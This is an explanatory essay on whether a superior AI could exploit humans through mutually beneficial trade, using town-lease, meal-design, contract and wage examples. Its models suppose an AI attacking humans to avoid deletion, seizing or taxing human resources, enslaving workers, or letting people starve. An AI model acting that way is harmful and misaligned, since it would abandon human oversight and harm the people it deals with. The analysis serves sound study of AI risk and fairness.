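# Mutually advantageous exploitation in trade between humans and superior AI

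## What it means to exploit someone who gains from the deal

Mutually advantageous exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone in a deal that still leaves her better off than no deal would. Common examples are a factory that pays very low wages to workers who have no better offer and a shop that doubles its prices after a storm. Both sides agree to the trade and gain from it, yet many people think one side has treated the other badly. Worries about unfair exchange go back at least to Aristotle. Much of the current debate uses terms from *Exploitation*, a 1996 book by the American political philosopher Alan Wertheimer.

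The same problem could arise in trade between humans and superior AI, meaning an AI system or group of systems that far exceeds humans in nearly all economically useful abilities. Such a system might still have a use for things that people own, and people might gain by selling them. But a buyer that strong could offer terms that were unfair but that people would be foolish to refuse.

### Taking unfair advantage

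The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. Taking advantage of a weakness is not always unfair. A chess player who exploits a hole in an opponent's defence does nothing wrong, and neither does a surgeon who charges a reasonable fee for a life-saving operation, although the patient can hardly say no. Wertheimer and Zwolinski's *Exploitation* (2001), an earlier version of the same entry, uses the surgeon to show that dealing with a desperate person is exploitation only if the terms are unfair.

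The exploiter must also gain from the deal. An employer who refuses to hire a man because of his race wrongs him but does not exploit him, because the employer gains nothing from the refusal.

Wertheimer, as quoted by Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025), defines mutually advantageous exploitation as a case where one party gains unfairly or excessively from a transaction that benefits the other. Malmqvist and Szigeti call this approach, which treats exploitation as unfair distribution, the most influential in liberal political philosophy, though they prefer to explain the wrong as a kind of social subordination. The name can mislead because, as Wertheimer and Zwolinski point out, only the advantage is mutual, not the exploitation.

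Several more familiar wrongs look similar and need setting apart:

- Theft involves no agreement at all. Someone who takes a purse from a sleeping woman never engages her will.
- Fraud produces an agreement, but a defective one. A dealer who winds a car's odometer back from 90,000 miles to 50,000 has a buyer who does not know what she is agreeing to.
- Coercion works by threat. A gangster who wants $100 a week for not bombing a shop proposes to make the owner worse off if she refuses. A cleaner who wants $100 a week for sweeping it every night does not, and she can turn the cleaner down at no cost.
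- Harmful exploitation leaves the victim worse off overall, as slavery does.

The wrong in each of these is easy to find, so philosophers have spent more effort on deals that involve none of them. Wertheimer and Zwolinski describe the pure case, in which the weaker party knows the relevant facts, nobody threatens her, and the stronger party neither caused her predicament nor has any special duty to repair it. She chooses rationally among her options, though she would have turned the offer down if she had better ones.

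Some people deny that a deal can exploit someone who gains from it. Marxists and libertarians both tend to hold that a truly voluntary deal cannot be exploitative. Marxists infer that workers' consent is not fully voluntary, since capitalism exploits them, while libertarians infer that workers are not exploited, since nobody coerces them. Wertheimer and Zwolinski hold that even a truly voluntary deal can be exploitative. Other writers, such as the philosopher Allen Buchanan, include harm in the definition of exploitation. The dispute over the definition matters less than it seems to, because anyone who restricts the word to harmful deals still has to decide whether some beneficial deals are unfair, and needs another name for them if they are.

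Exploitation is transactional when a particular deal is unfair, and structural when the unfairness lies in the rules or the distribution of property. A trader who behaves decently by the standards of the market may still profit from structural unfairness. The two kinds can occur together. Wertheimer's theory is mainly about single deals, which are the easier place to start.

### Surplus and the two baselines

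People trade because they value the same thing differently. In the encyclopedia entry's example, the owner of a used television would sell it for $50 or more, and a buyer would pay up to $100. These limits are their reservation prices. The $50 between them is the surplus, the total gain that the trade creates. At a price of $75, each side gains $25.

Let *s* be the seller's reservation price, *b* the buyer's, and *p* the price they settle on. The seller gains *p* − *s* and the buyer gains *b* − *p*, so the total surplus is *b* − *s* whatever the price. The price only determines how that surplus is divided, and within the range from *s* to *b* every extra dollar for one side comes from the other.

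The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that in a mutually advantageous deal the exploiter does not gain at the victim's expense. Wertheimer and Zwolinski reply with an example. After a blizzard, a hardware store owner raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30. A customer who needs the shovel badly, and would have paid more than $30, buys one. Whether she has lost anything depends on the baseline. She has gained relative to the no-deal baseline, which is how she would fare without this trade, because the shovel is worth more to her than the money. But she has lost $15 to the store owner relative to the fair-deal baseline, which is how she would fare if the trade took place on fair terms, assuming the ordinary price was fair.

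Both comparisons are true, and together they give a test for mutually advantageous exploitation. If *p*\* is the fair price, a buyer exploits a seller in this way only if the price *p* is above *s* and below *p*\*. Below *s*, the seller would be worse off than with no deal, so the exploitation would be harmful. At *p*\* or above, she has no complaint about the price.

Almost every good bargain has drawbacks, since the buyer would rather keep her money and the worker would often rather have the day off. Wertheimer and Zwolinski therefore count a deal as beneficial to a person when its benefits to her outweigh its drawbacks, all things considered. A reservation price that leaves out a real drawback, such as a danger the seller has overlooked, will make a harmful deal look beneficial.

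### The town and its site

Suppose a town owns land that is worth $10 million a year to it, counting everything the town uses it for. A superior AI could get $1,010 million a year of value from using the land for its own operations. The AI offers $11 million a year. The town's council understands the offer, has no better one, and accepts.

The surplus is $1,010 million minus $10 million, or $1,000 million a year. The town gets $1 million of that, or 0.1%, and the AI gets the other $999 million. For comparison, the table also includes a rent of $100 million, chosen only to show the arithmetic.

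| Outcome | Town's gain over no deal | AI's gain over no deal | Town's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | $0 | $0 | none |
| Rent of $11 million | $1 million | $999 million | 0.1% |
| Rent of $100 million | $90 million | $910 million | 9% |

If the fair rent were $100 million a year, the town would be $1 million a year better off accepting $11 million than with no deal, but $89 million a year worse off than with a fair one. The council could truthfully tell voters that the town had made money, and its critics would be right that the AI had kept $89 million a year that in fairness belonged to the town.

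The fair rent could be $11 million, $100 million, or much more, depending on which of the rival tests of a fair split is used. A share of 0.1% does not by itself prove unfairness, though it looks bad. The no-deal baseline removes only this one trade. The AI still exists, keeps its holdings, and deals with everyone else. The town's gain from the lease therefore doesn't show whether the town is better off than it would be in a world without such an AI.

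### Who the trader would be

"The AI pays" can mean that the AI trades with its own property and keeps the $999 million, or that a firm owns the AI and keeps the money. The town gains $1 million either way. If a firm owns the AI and its shareholders are people, humans gain the full $1,000 million, and the town has a complaint against other humans who used a very capable tool. That case is close to the sweatshop and hardware store cases. If the AI keeps the money, humans gain only the town's $1 million, and the supposed exploiter may or may not have interests to benefit or a conscience to appeal to.

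Only the second arrangement, in which someone else owns the AI, resembles what happens now. At Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff, as Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. AI systems already make payments, negotiate and enter into legal agreements, according to *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), which argues against giving AI legal personhood. The shop operates on a far smaller scale than a billion-dollar lease, and the ability to set prices does not give an agent ownership of the revenue.

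The law mostly keeps AIs from owning property. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four US states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. In September 2026, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel was preparing a bill to confirm that an AI cannot be a person (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). In Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez has said that an AI agent probably could not start a limited liability company under existing rules, according to Government Technology.

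*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage day to day. At the agent's direction, the company could hold and sell property, take on debts, and sue. It would have a single member, responsible for keeping it adequately funded. The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), would require that member to be an entity organised under Delaware law and to swear that it can shut the agent down. So the agent would control property without owning it, and only for as long as the member and the state allowed. According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature as of November 19, 2026. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the chairman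 of the US House Oversight Committee wrote to the governor in October asking for documents about it.

A bill from Argentina's government comes nearest to giving an AI property of its own. It would create "non-human corporations", which AI agents could run, and which could sign contracts and hold assets without needing human shareholders. But Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that even the most autonomous version needs a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation. It was still a bill in late September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' warnings that it would turn the country into a laboratory of impunity. Firms already own AIs that trade, though none yet on the scale of the example,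 but an AI trader that owns what it earns is hypothetical for now.

### Moral weight and moral force

If the $11 million lease is exploitative, two questions remain: how wrong it is, and what the parties or the state may or should do about it. Wertheimer calls the first the moral weight of exploitation and the second its moral force. In a review, Gorr (1998) describes Wertheimer's book as an analysis of the ordinary idea of exploitation followed by a first serious attempt at these two topics.

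A resident's view of the AI's offer does not settle whether the law should intervene. A resident might think the offer shameful and still oppose a law that voided the lease, because without the lease the town loses its $1 million and may get nothing in return. The philosopher Allen Wood has warned that blocking an exploitative deal can leave the vulnerable party worse off than the deal would have. Another resident might think the offer no worse than hard bargaining and still favour a legal minimum rent. If the AI has no rival bidder and would pay $100 million rather than lose the site, a minimum at that level would bring the town another $89 million a year. Wertheimer and Zwolinski accept this kind of strategic argument where the stronger party has a monopoly, but not in a highly competitive market, where there is no better price to extract.

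Exploitation can also be addressed without prohibiting the deal. Wood distinguishes interfering with a deal from redistributing resources so that the weaker party no longer needs to accept it. A town with other income could hold out for more. Someone who asks only whether the lease should be legal will overlook redistribution, and may also treat a "yes" as proof that the terms are fair.

Weight is the harder of the two to establish. When exploitation harms its victim, the harm largely explains the wrong. Compared with no deal, the town has suffered no harm. Nobody deceived or threatened it, and we may suppose the AI was free not to make an offer. Defenders of the non-worseness claim infer that the lease cannot be morally worse than making no offer, which was permissible. The fair-deal baseline suggests a reply, since the town may have received less than it should have. But it does not explain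 why a buyer that owed the town no deal should owe it a fair one.

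## What humans would gain from trade with superior AI

The town gains $1 million a year because it owns land that the AI wants. Most people own no such land and live by selling their work, nearly all of which a superior AI could do better. The main economic argument that people could still sell their work rests on comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo used in the early nineteenth century to explain trade between countries.

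### Designs and meals

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 designs or 100 meals, and a person can make 1 design or 1 meal. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up 10 designs for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only 1. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in making meals.

The AI gains if it buys a meal for less than 10 designs, and the human gains if she sells one for more than 1 design. Those are their reservation prices, and the surplus is 9 designs per meal.

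| Price of a meal | Her gain | AI's gain | Her share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 designs | 0.01 designs | 8.99 designs | 0.1% |
| 5.5 designs | 4.5 designs | 4.5 designs | 50% |
| 9.9 designs | 8.9 designs | 0.1 designs | 99% |

The principle does not fix the price within this range. At a price of 1.01 designs per meal, an hour of cooking earns her designs that would have taken her an hour and 36 seconds to make. The AI does less than four seconds of work for a meal that would have taken it 36 seconds to cook.

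The price depends largely on how many AIs are buying. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter about work once AI can do everything people do, points to a standard result in trade theory. When one trading partner is very large, it makes both goods, and its own costs determine their relative price. In the example, AIs that competed with each other and still cooked some of their own meals would bid the price of a meal up to 10 designs. The person would get the whole surplus, and the AIs would do no better than if they cooked the meals themselves. A single AI with no rivals could offer her 1.01 designs. Whether the competitive price would be fair is a separate question.

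The gains also depend on how uneven the AI's abilities are. If it became ten times faster only at designing, it could make 100 designs in the time it needs to cook a meal, and a meal could trade for anywhere from 1 to 100 designs. If it became ten times faster only at cooking, it could make 1 design in the time it needs to cook a meal, the same as she can, and neither could gain by trading. If it became ten times faster at both, the range would not change.

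### Conditions for trade

Ricardo's principle compares trading with not trading, but a sufficiently strong AI might also be able to take what it wants. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gives the example of Europeans in America, to whom the land could be worth more than the labour of the people living on it. Colonists traded with Native Americans in furs, deerskins and other goods, and also took their land. The argument that humans would gain from trade therefore holds only if the AI prefers trading to taking, whether because people can defend themselves, the law punishes theft, or the AI has scruples.

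Dealing with people must also take less time than the trade saves. Even at the lowest price in the example, buying a meal saves the AI only 32.4 seconds. If explaining the order and checking the dish takes longer than that, the AI will cook for itself. A general improvement in AI does hurt the human here, because an AI ten times faster at everything would save only 3.24 seconds per meal, while briefing the person would take just as long.

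And people must own something the AI wants, which could be land, metals, or labour that it can't replace more cheaply.

Sceptics of trade between humans and superior AI often point out that humans do not trade with ants. Ants could do useful jobs, such as clearing up crumbs or cleaning the insides of pipes, and they would work for sugar, but nobody can explain the job to an ant or hold it to a bargain. A superior AI could talk to people, so the comparison is too gloomy about communication. It may still be too hopeful overall, because people cannot build a better ant, but a superior AI might build a machine that did a person's job with less energy and less supervision.

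Another problem is that humans may earn too little to live on, as happened with working horses. Britain had 3.25 million of them in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark observed that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that this wage would not have paid for its feed. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that comparative advantage is a principle about who should do which task and does not ensure that the pay will be enough to live on.

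*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) defends an earlier post, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, against the comparison between human workers and horses. It argues that engines could replace horses completely while AIs are imperfect substitutes for people, that people, unlike horses, can use new technology to raise their own output, and that people own the AIs and will spend some of the proceeds on each other's services. These differences are real today. But people would lose the advantage of ownership if AIs owned themselves, and an AI that could do every job, with any equipment, would be close to a perfect substitute.

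### Contracts as an alternative to conflict

The law could help make it more attractive for AIs to trade with humans than to take from them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs with their own goals the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They aim to protect humans, and leave open whether AIs have any welfare to protect.

One model starts from current law, under which an AI is property. Its owner may delete or retrain it, so an AI whose goals differ from the owner's has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to act before it does. In the model, each side can either try to disable the other permanently or leave it alone. The model's numbers are illustrative.

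| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, getting 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't attack and 1,000 instead of 0 if it does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each.

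Salib and Goldstein argue that a bare right against deletion would not reliably prevent conflict. In one version of their model, humans respond to such a right by making the AI work for them. The AI obeys because its payoff is 1,500, compared with 1,000 if it fought. Humans get 3,500, while the AI gets half of what it would have if humans had left it alone. This arrangement is fragile because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer it to leaving the AI alone. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to satisfy both.

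Contracts avoid this problem because they create value instead of moving it from one side to the other. Courts can enforce ordinary deals, such as trading computing power for a vaccine, but they couldn't enforce a contract not to attack, since the victor in a war would leave no court to do so. In the model, each completed deal gives each side a payoff of 3, and the two sides can keep trading indefinitely. After 1,667 deals, each has earned 5,001, more than a surprise attack would have brought.

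The result depends on how much less later gains are worth than present ones. Salib and Goldstein leave out this discounting and say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more rounds. With a constant discount rate, more rounds may not be enough. If a unit in the next round is worth δ units now, an endless series of deals worth 3 each has a total value of 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At a discount rate of 5% a year, daily deals meet this condition, but weekly deals do not, however long they continue.

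Even when both sides are patient, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. Contract rights make peace possible, but each side must also expect the other to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help coordinate those expectations.

The model also gives both sides the same 3 per deal. Suppose the AI instead kept 4.99 of the 6 and left humans 1.01, barely more than the 1 they would have without a deal. The AI would pass 5,000 after 1,003 deals, and humans only after 4,951. Terms that favor the AI therefore weaken the humans' reason to keep the peace.

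Salib and Goldstein cite studies of people as evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Both studies concern groups with roughly equal abilities. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to "moderately powerful" AIs, for which an all-out conflict would be risky. They accept that a much stronger system might need nothing from humans and face no threat from them.

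### What the AI is short of

Trade gives AIs a reason to keep the peace only while people have something left to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that if people sell their land and metals to AIs, this incentive ends once the sale is complete. A town that leases its site can offer it again the next year, as long as the AI respects the town's title. In the long run, though, Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on human labour.

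Salib and Goldstein illustrate comparative advantage with Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays Betty, a slower accountant, $300 to do them. Alice hires Betty because her own time is scarce. An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of computer chips or energy than of time. Salib and Goldstein show that the outcome for people depends on which of the two is scarce.

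An AI might want only to discover prime numbers. If a shortage of chips limits its progress, every hour of chip time it spends steering repair robots is an hour not spent finding primes. People don't run on chips, so it makes sense for the AI to hire them to maintain its servers, paying them in energy or vaccine formulas. People could become very rich. If a shortage of energy is the limit instead, the AI gains nothing by hiring people, because they also need energy and it can maintain the servers with less than a human worker uses. Its incentive, they write, would be to take over power production and let humans starve.

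Human labour keeps its value to an AI, however intelligent, if the AI is always short of some resource that people do not compete for and always has a valuable use for more of it. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026) argues that scarce computing power will force machines to specialise, leaving people the work that calls for judgment, physical presence or improvisation.

That seems most plausible in the short run. An AI that is short of chips has a strong reason to make more, but chip factories and data centres use land, energy and materials. As the AI builds more of them, the shortage may shift from chips to these resources, which people also need.

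### When the AI can simply take

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what happens as humans lose the means to stop an AI from stealing. The AI in the model does not care about human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. Thompson considers this AI in four situations.

1. **A government can punish the AI.** The AI chooses whether to trade or steal, and people then decide whether to punish theft. They will do so only if punishment costs them less than the theft does. If it does, the AI expects punishment and trades. Otherwise it steals.
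2. **The AI is too strong to punish, but it has rivals.** Equally strong AIs control other areas, and people can move there. If the local AI takes everything, people shift production to a rival for good. It can avoid this by skimming, which means taking only part of the zinc.
3. **The AI has no rivals.** People cannot leave, but if they lose everything they will have little reason to produce more. The AI can tax them instead, leaving enough to keep them working. Thompson borrows here from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory has an interest in its prosperity.
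4. **The AI has only one chance to take anything.** This time people move first, and they produce just enough to live on. With almost nothing to steal, a patient AI pays in advance for zinc that people will make later. An impatient one ignores them.

In the second and third situations, the AI compares a large gain now with smaller gains that continue. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything once, *T* what it gets each period by skimming or taxing, and *s* what it gets in each later period after taking everything. It holds back if δ(*S* − *s*) is at least *S* − *T*, where δ is its discount factor. Say the values of *S*, *T* and *s* are 100, 60 and 20. By taking everything, the AI gains an extra 40 now but loses 40 in every later period, so it holds back if it values the next period at least half as much as this one. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient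 enough.

Thompson presents this as an optimistic result because the worst outcome occurs only if people have no effective sanctions and no way out, and the AI is also short-sighted. But the result is about avoiding catastrophe rather than gaining from trade. In the two middle situations, the AI skims or taxes and never trades, because Thompson assumes that buying zinc is worth less to it than even the little it could still take after ruining its suppliers. People get nothing in return for what the AI takes, so even a moderate tax is theft and not mutually advantageous exploitation.

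Thompson also describes human welfare as getting worse at each step, but the payoffs do not quite support this. In the fourth situation a patient AI pays for its zinc, and people get their best possible result, the same as when a government protects them. They do well because they can refuse to produce. An AI able to force people to work would remove that protection. Thompson discusses enslavement as a variant of the third situation, in which the AI would give its workers food, education and medical care as long as this raised their output.

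### What work would pay

Restrepo works out what human labour would earn if people and machines traded in competitive markets. In the model, machines can do every kind of work if they have enough computing power. Suppose it takes α units of computing power to replace an hour of a nurse's work, and one more unit adds *A* to the economy's output. In the long run, no employer will pay the nurse more than *A* × α an hour, because at any higher wage the machine is cheaper.

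Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Growth would eventually stall without bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy. Machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows, and humans may keep doing some of it. Fortune (2026) reported this as a finding that most jobs are not important enough to automate. This is limited good news for the people in those jobs, because in the model they keep the work when there are enough of them to hold wages so low that replacing them would waste compute.

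Suppose for simplicity that all work is bottleneck work. Output then approaches *A* × (*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is the compute in the economy's machines and *H* is the compute it would take to replicate all human work. Workers' share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). This share is half when *Q* equals *H* and falls to 1% when *Q* is 99 times *H*, even if no one's wage has fallen.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains at the higher figure would supply less than one part in 10^26 of that total. The world's computers now perform about 10^21 operations per second, so by this measure people still supply nearly all of the world's computation.

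In the example of designs and meals, Restrepo's bottleneck workers would sell their meals for 10 designs. They get the full value of the compute they save, which is the best possible price, yet their share of income still shrinks towards zero. A vanishing labour share therefore doesn't show that AIs are underpaying people, and a fair price for labour wouldn't prevent it.

Pay can also rise while labour's share of output falls. The average wage equals output per hour multiplied by labour's share of it, so if output per hour doubles from $100 to $200 while the share drops from 60% to 50%, the wage rises from $60 to $100. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, labour's share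 is above the level that would maximise wages. But their data come from past automation, and they assume competition. They would expect wages to fall too if the share fell because employers had gained market power.

### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before the transition, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce as before. If such a zone would raise total output, a competitive economy would already have created one. Since it hasn't, workers must be earning at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it. The claim is about workers' combined earnings, and some workers could lose a great deal. Where new software can take over the last remaining task in an occupation and machines are plentiful, wages in that occupation drop at once.

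The argument also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Land and energy are obvious candidates.

Suppose the cook sells eight meals a day at the top price of 10 designs each, earning 80 designs. At first the land and energy that keep her alive cost 20 designs a day. Then AIs find a way to make 500 designs a day with the same land and energy, and competition raises the cost to 500. She still has a comparative advantage in cooking and still gets the best possible price for her meals, but she can no longer live on what she earns. If she owned the land and the energy supply, she could keep living off them or charge the AIs 500 designs a day to use them.

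Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, combined income from wages and scarce resources would still rise. Restrepo adds that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of humanity as a whole at present, but it would not help tenants, and it would stop being true if AIs bought up the land. Restrepo also assumes that people own the compute, and suggests sharing the income from it. If superior AIs owned themselves and their machines, people would have only their wages and whatever other property they still held.

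Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo. (This is Neil Thompson, an MIT economist, not the author of the zinc model.) They note that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas today's economy is already partly automated, and automating the rest may not help workers. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They add that the owners of AI firms might become powerful enough to stop markets from paying workers what they contribute.

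Neither side calculates how low wages could fall if land or energy ran short. The argument that they could fall below subsistence relies on examples like the cook's and on what happened to horses. These show that comparative advantage does not rule out such wages, but not how likely they are.

### Better off than what

The word "gain" has meant different things in these arguments. Salib and Goldstein mostly measure trade against war, and the zinc model measures restraint against plunder. Almost anything looks good next to those. Three other comparisons are more useful for judging whether trade with AI leaves people better off:

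- **No deal with this AI.** This is the no-deal baseline, which removes one trade and leaves all the others in place.
- **Humans trading only among themselves.** AIs exist and keep what they own, but nobody buys from them or sells to them. Restrepo's zone without AI is a small-scale version.
- **The world before AI.** No AI has yet taken over any work, bought any land or invented any medicine.

The town example shows how much these can differ. Suppose that before AI its residents had $100 million a year between them after paying for food, energy and housing. Many were designers whose customers elsewhere now buy designs from AIs. AI demand for land and power has also raised the cost of living. Together, these changes have reduced the residents' total to $60 million, and the lease raises it to $61 million. If people everywhere stopped trading with AIs, the designers would get their customers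 back, but the AIs would keep the power stations they had already bought, and the residents would have $85 million.

Now suppose the case is the same except that other AIs, unconnected with the lease, sell medicines worth $50 million a year more to the residents than their price.

| | Without the medicines | With the medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Town signs the lease | $61 million | $111 million |
| No deal with this AI | $60 million | $110 million |
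| Humans trade only among themselves | $85 million | $85 million |
| Before AI | $100 million | $100 million |

With or without the medicines, the same lease leaves the residents $1 million better off than no deal. Without the medicines, they are still $24 million worse off than if humans traded only among themselves and $39 million worse off than before AI. With the medicines, they are $26 million better off than if humans traded only among themselves and $11 million better off than before AI.

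A council deciding whether to sign should look at the $1 million, because refusing would not bring back the designers' customers. The customers would return only if people everywhere decided to stop dealing with AIs, and in the second case those people would lose the medicines.

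## Dividing the gains: equal shares, bargaining solutions and basic needs

The AI's offer of $11 million leaves the town $1 million a year better off, but whether it is fair depends on how the gains ought to be divided. Berkey notes in *The Exploitation of Work* that anyone who objects to a deal because it distributes its benefits unfairly needs an account of a fair distribution. On some accounts, fairness depends on how the parties reached their price, or how they came to own what they trade. On others, it depends only on the outcome: whether the two sides gained equally, whether they split the gains as rational bargainers would, or whether the weaker side got enough to live on. For the same site, these outcome standards give rents that differ by hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

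### Equal shares

A fair exchange seems to be an equal one, but it is less clear what should be equal. The nineteenth-century American writer Stephen Pearl Andrews thought that each side should give as much labour as it received. This rule works badly when one side is far more productive. In the example of designs and meals, the AI makes 1,000 designs in the hour a person takes to cook a meal but will give at most 10 for it, so the rule would forbid every trade the AI would accept. Requiring the goods to be of equal value is no better, since people trade only because they value the goods differently.

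A more promising idea is to divide the surplus equally. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an hour of a worker's labour is worth $10 to an employer. The worker needs $2 an hour to subsist and has no other options, so the employer pays $3. The employer takes $7 of the $8 surplus, which looks unfair. An equal split would mean a wage of $6.

The equal-split price is halfway between the two reservation prices, (*s* + *b*)/2. For the town's site, the reservation prices are $10 million and $1,010 million a year, so the equal-split price is $510 million and each side gains $500 million. By this standard, the AI's offer is $499 million too low.

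To apply the rule, the town would need to know what the site is worth to the AI, and the AI has a reason to understate it. If the AI persuaded the council that the site was worth only $110 million a year to it, an apparently equal split would set the rent at $60 million.

A more basic objection is that the weaker party sometimes gains the most. Suppose a hiker lost in the desert would pay $1 million to stay alive, and a stranger sells her a bottle of water for $1,000. The water is worth almost nothing to the stranger, so the trade creates a surplus of about $1 million, and the hiker keeps 99.9% of it. If taking most of the surplus made someone an exploiter, the hiker would be exploiting the stranger. To split the surplus equally, he would have to charge her about $500,000. A more desperate buyer gains more from buying at a given price, which makes the "equal" price higher. According to the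 encyclopedia entry, few current theories of exploitation rely on equality, because it fails in cases like this.

Snyder (2008), in *Needs Exploitation*, similarly argues that the long queues outside many sweatshops suggest the jobs are worth a great deal to workers, perhaps more than their labour is worth to the owners.

A superior AI could easily be in the stranger's position. Suppose it discovers a cure for a fatal disease, which costs $100 a dose to make, and charges $10,000. A patient who would have paid $1 million gains $990,000, about 99% of the surplus. By the standard of equal division, she is exploiting the AI, and she would have no complaint unless it charged more than $500,050. Most people would object at a much lower price. If the AI replied that its research was expensive, it would be making an argument about its costs, which doesn't support an equal split.

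The equal-split price also depends on how much money the patient has. If she has only $20,000, she cannot pay more than that, so the price falls to $10,050. The AI would charge poor patients less than rich ones, but it would still take about half of what this patient has.

Valdman (2009), in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, offers a test that fits these cases better, which is that people have an obligation not to extract excessive benefits from those who cannot reasonably refuse. The hiker and the patient cannot reasonably refuse, so whether the seller exploits them depends on how much the seller takes, however much they gain. Malmqvist and Szigeti describe a desert café that sells water to thirsty hikers at about the price other customers pay. These hikers are just as vulnerable, but the café does not exploit them. The test still needs a standard for what makes a benefit excessive. The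 price other customers pay suggests a market standard, which is a different kind of test.

The desert case shows that equal division fails as a general test, but $510 million may still be the right rent for the site. The town is not desperate, and at $11 million the AI takes nearly all the gain, so equal division and ordinary intuition both support a higher rent.

### Nash's bargaining solution

Equal division treats a dollar as worth the same to both sides. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) instead used utility, a number that represents a party's preferences, including those between gambles. Suppose the town would be equally happy with a guaranteed rent of $100 million or a coin toss between $10 million and $1,010 million. The utility of $100 million is then halfway between the utilities of the other two amounts.

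Utility numbers have no natural zero or unit. Nash set the utility of no deal at zero for both sides, which still leaves each side's unit arbitrary. He then proved that only one way of choosing a deal satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The parties do not settle on a deal if another available deal would be better for both.
- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number does not change the deal.
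- **Symmetry.** If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally. Nash describes this as expressing equal bargaining skill.
- **Independence.** Ruling out deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the deal they choose.

The solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' utility gains. To see why, choose the units so that each side gains exactly 1 from that deal. No available deal can then give gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and the first deal would have a product above 1, which is supposed to be the maximum. Now add imaginary deals until the options form a symmetrical set in which the gains still never add up to more than 2. By symmetry and efficiency, the parties would choose a gain of 1 each. By independence, they would make the same choice without the imaginary deals.

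If both sides' utility rises linearly with money, Nash's solution gives them equal profits, so the rent is again $510 million. But a town with an income of $10 million would probably care much more about its first extra $10 million than about its fiftieth.

Suppose the site provides the town's whole income of $10 million, and the town's utility is the natural logarithm of its income. Each doubling of income then adds the same amount of utility. The AI's utility is linear in money, which is plausible if it is so rich that $1,000 million hardly changes its position. If the town gains *g* million dollars a year, its utility rises by ln(10 + *g*) − ln(10), which equals ln(1 + *g*/10). The AI's utility rises by 1,000 − *g*. Nash's solution is the value of *g* that maximises

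ln(1 + *g*/10) × (1,000 − *g*).

| Rent | Town's money gain | Town's utility gain | AI's utility gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11 million | $1 million | 0.10 | 999 | 95 |
| $110 million | $100 million | 2.40 | 900 | 2,158 |
| $241 million | $231 million | 3.18 | 769 | 2,447 |
| $285 million | $275 million | 3.35 | 725 | 2,429 |
| $510 million | $500 million | 3.93 | 500 | 1,966 |

At the maximum, the derivative is zero, so (1,000 − *g*)/(10 + *g*) = ln(1 + *g*/10). The numerical solution is *g* ≈ 231, so the town gains about $231 million a year and the AI gains about $769 million.

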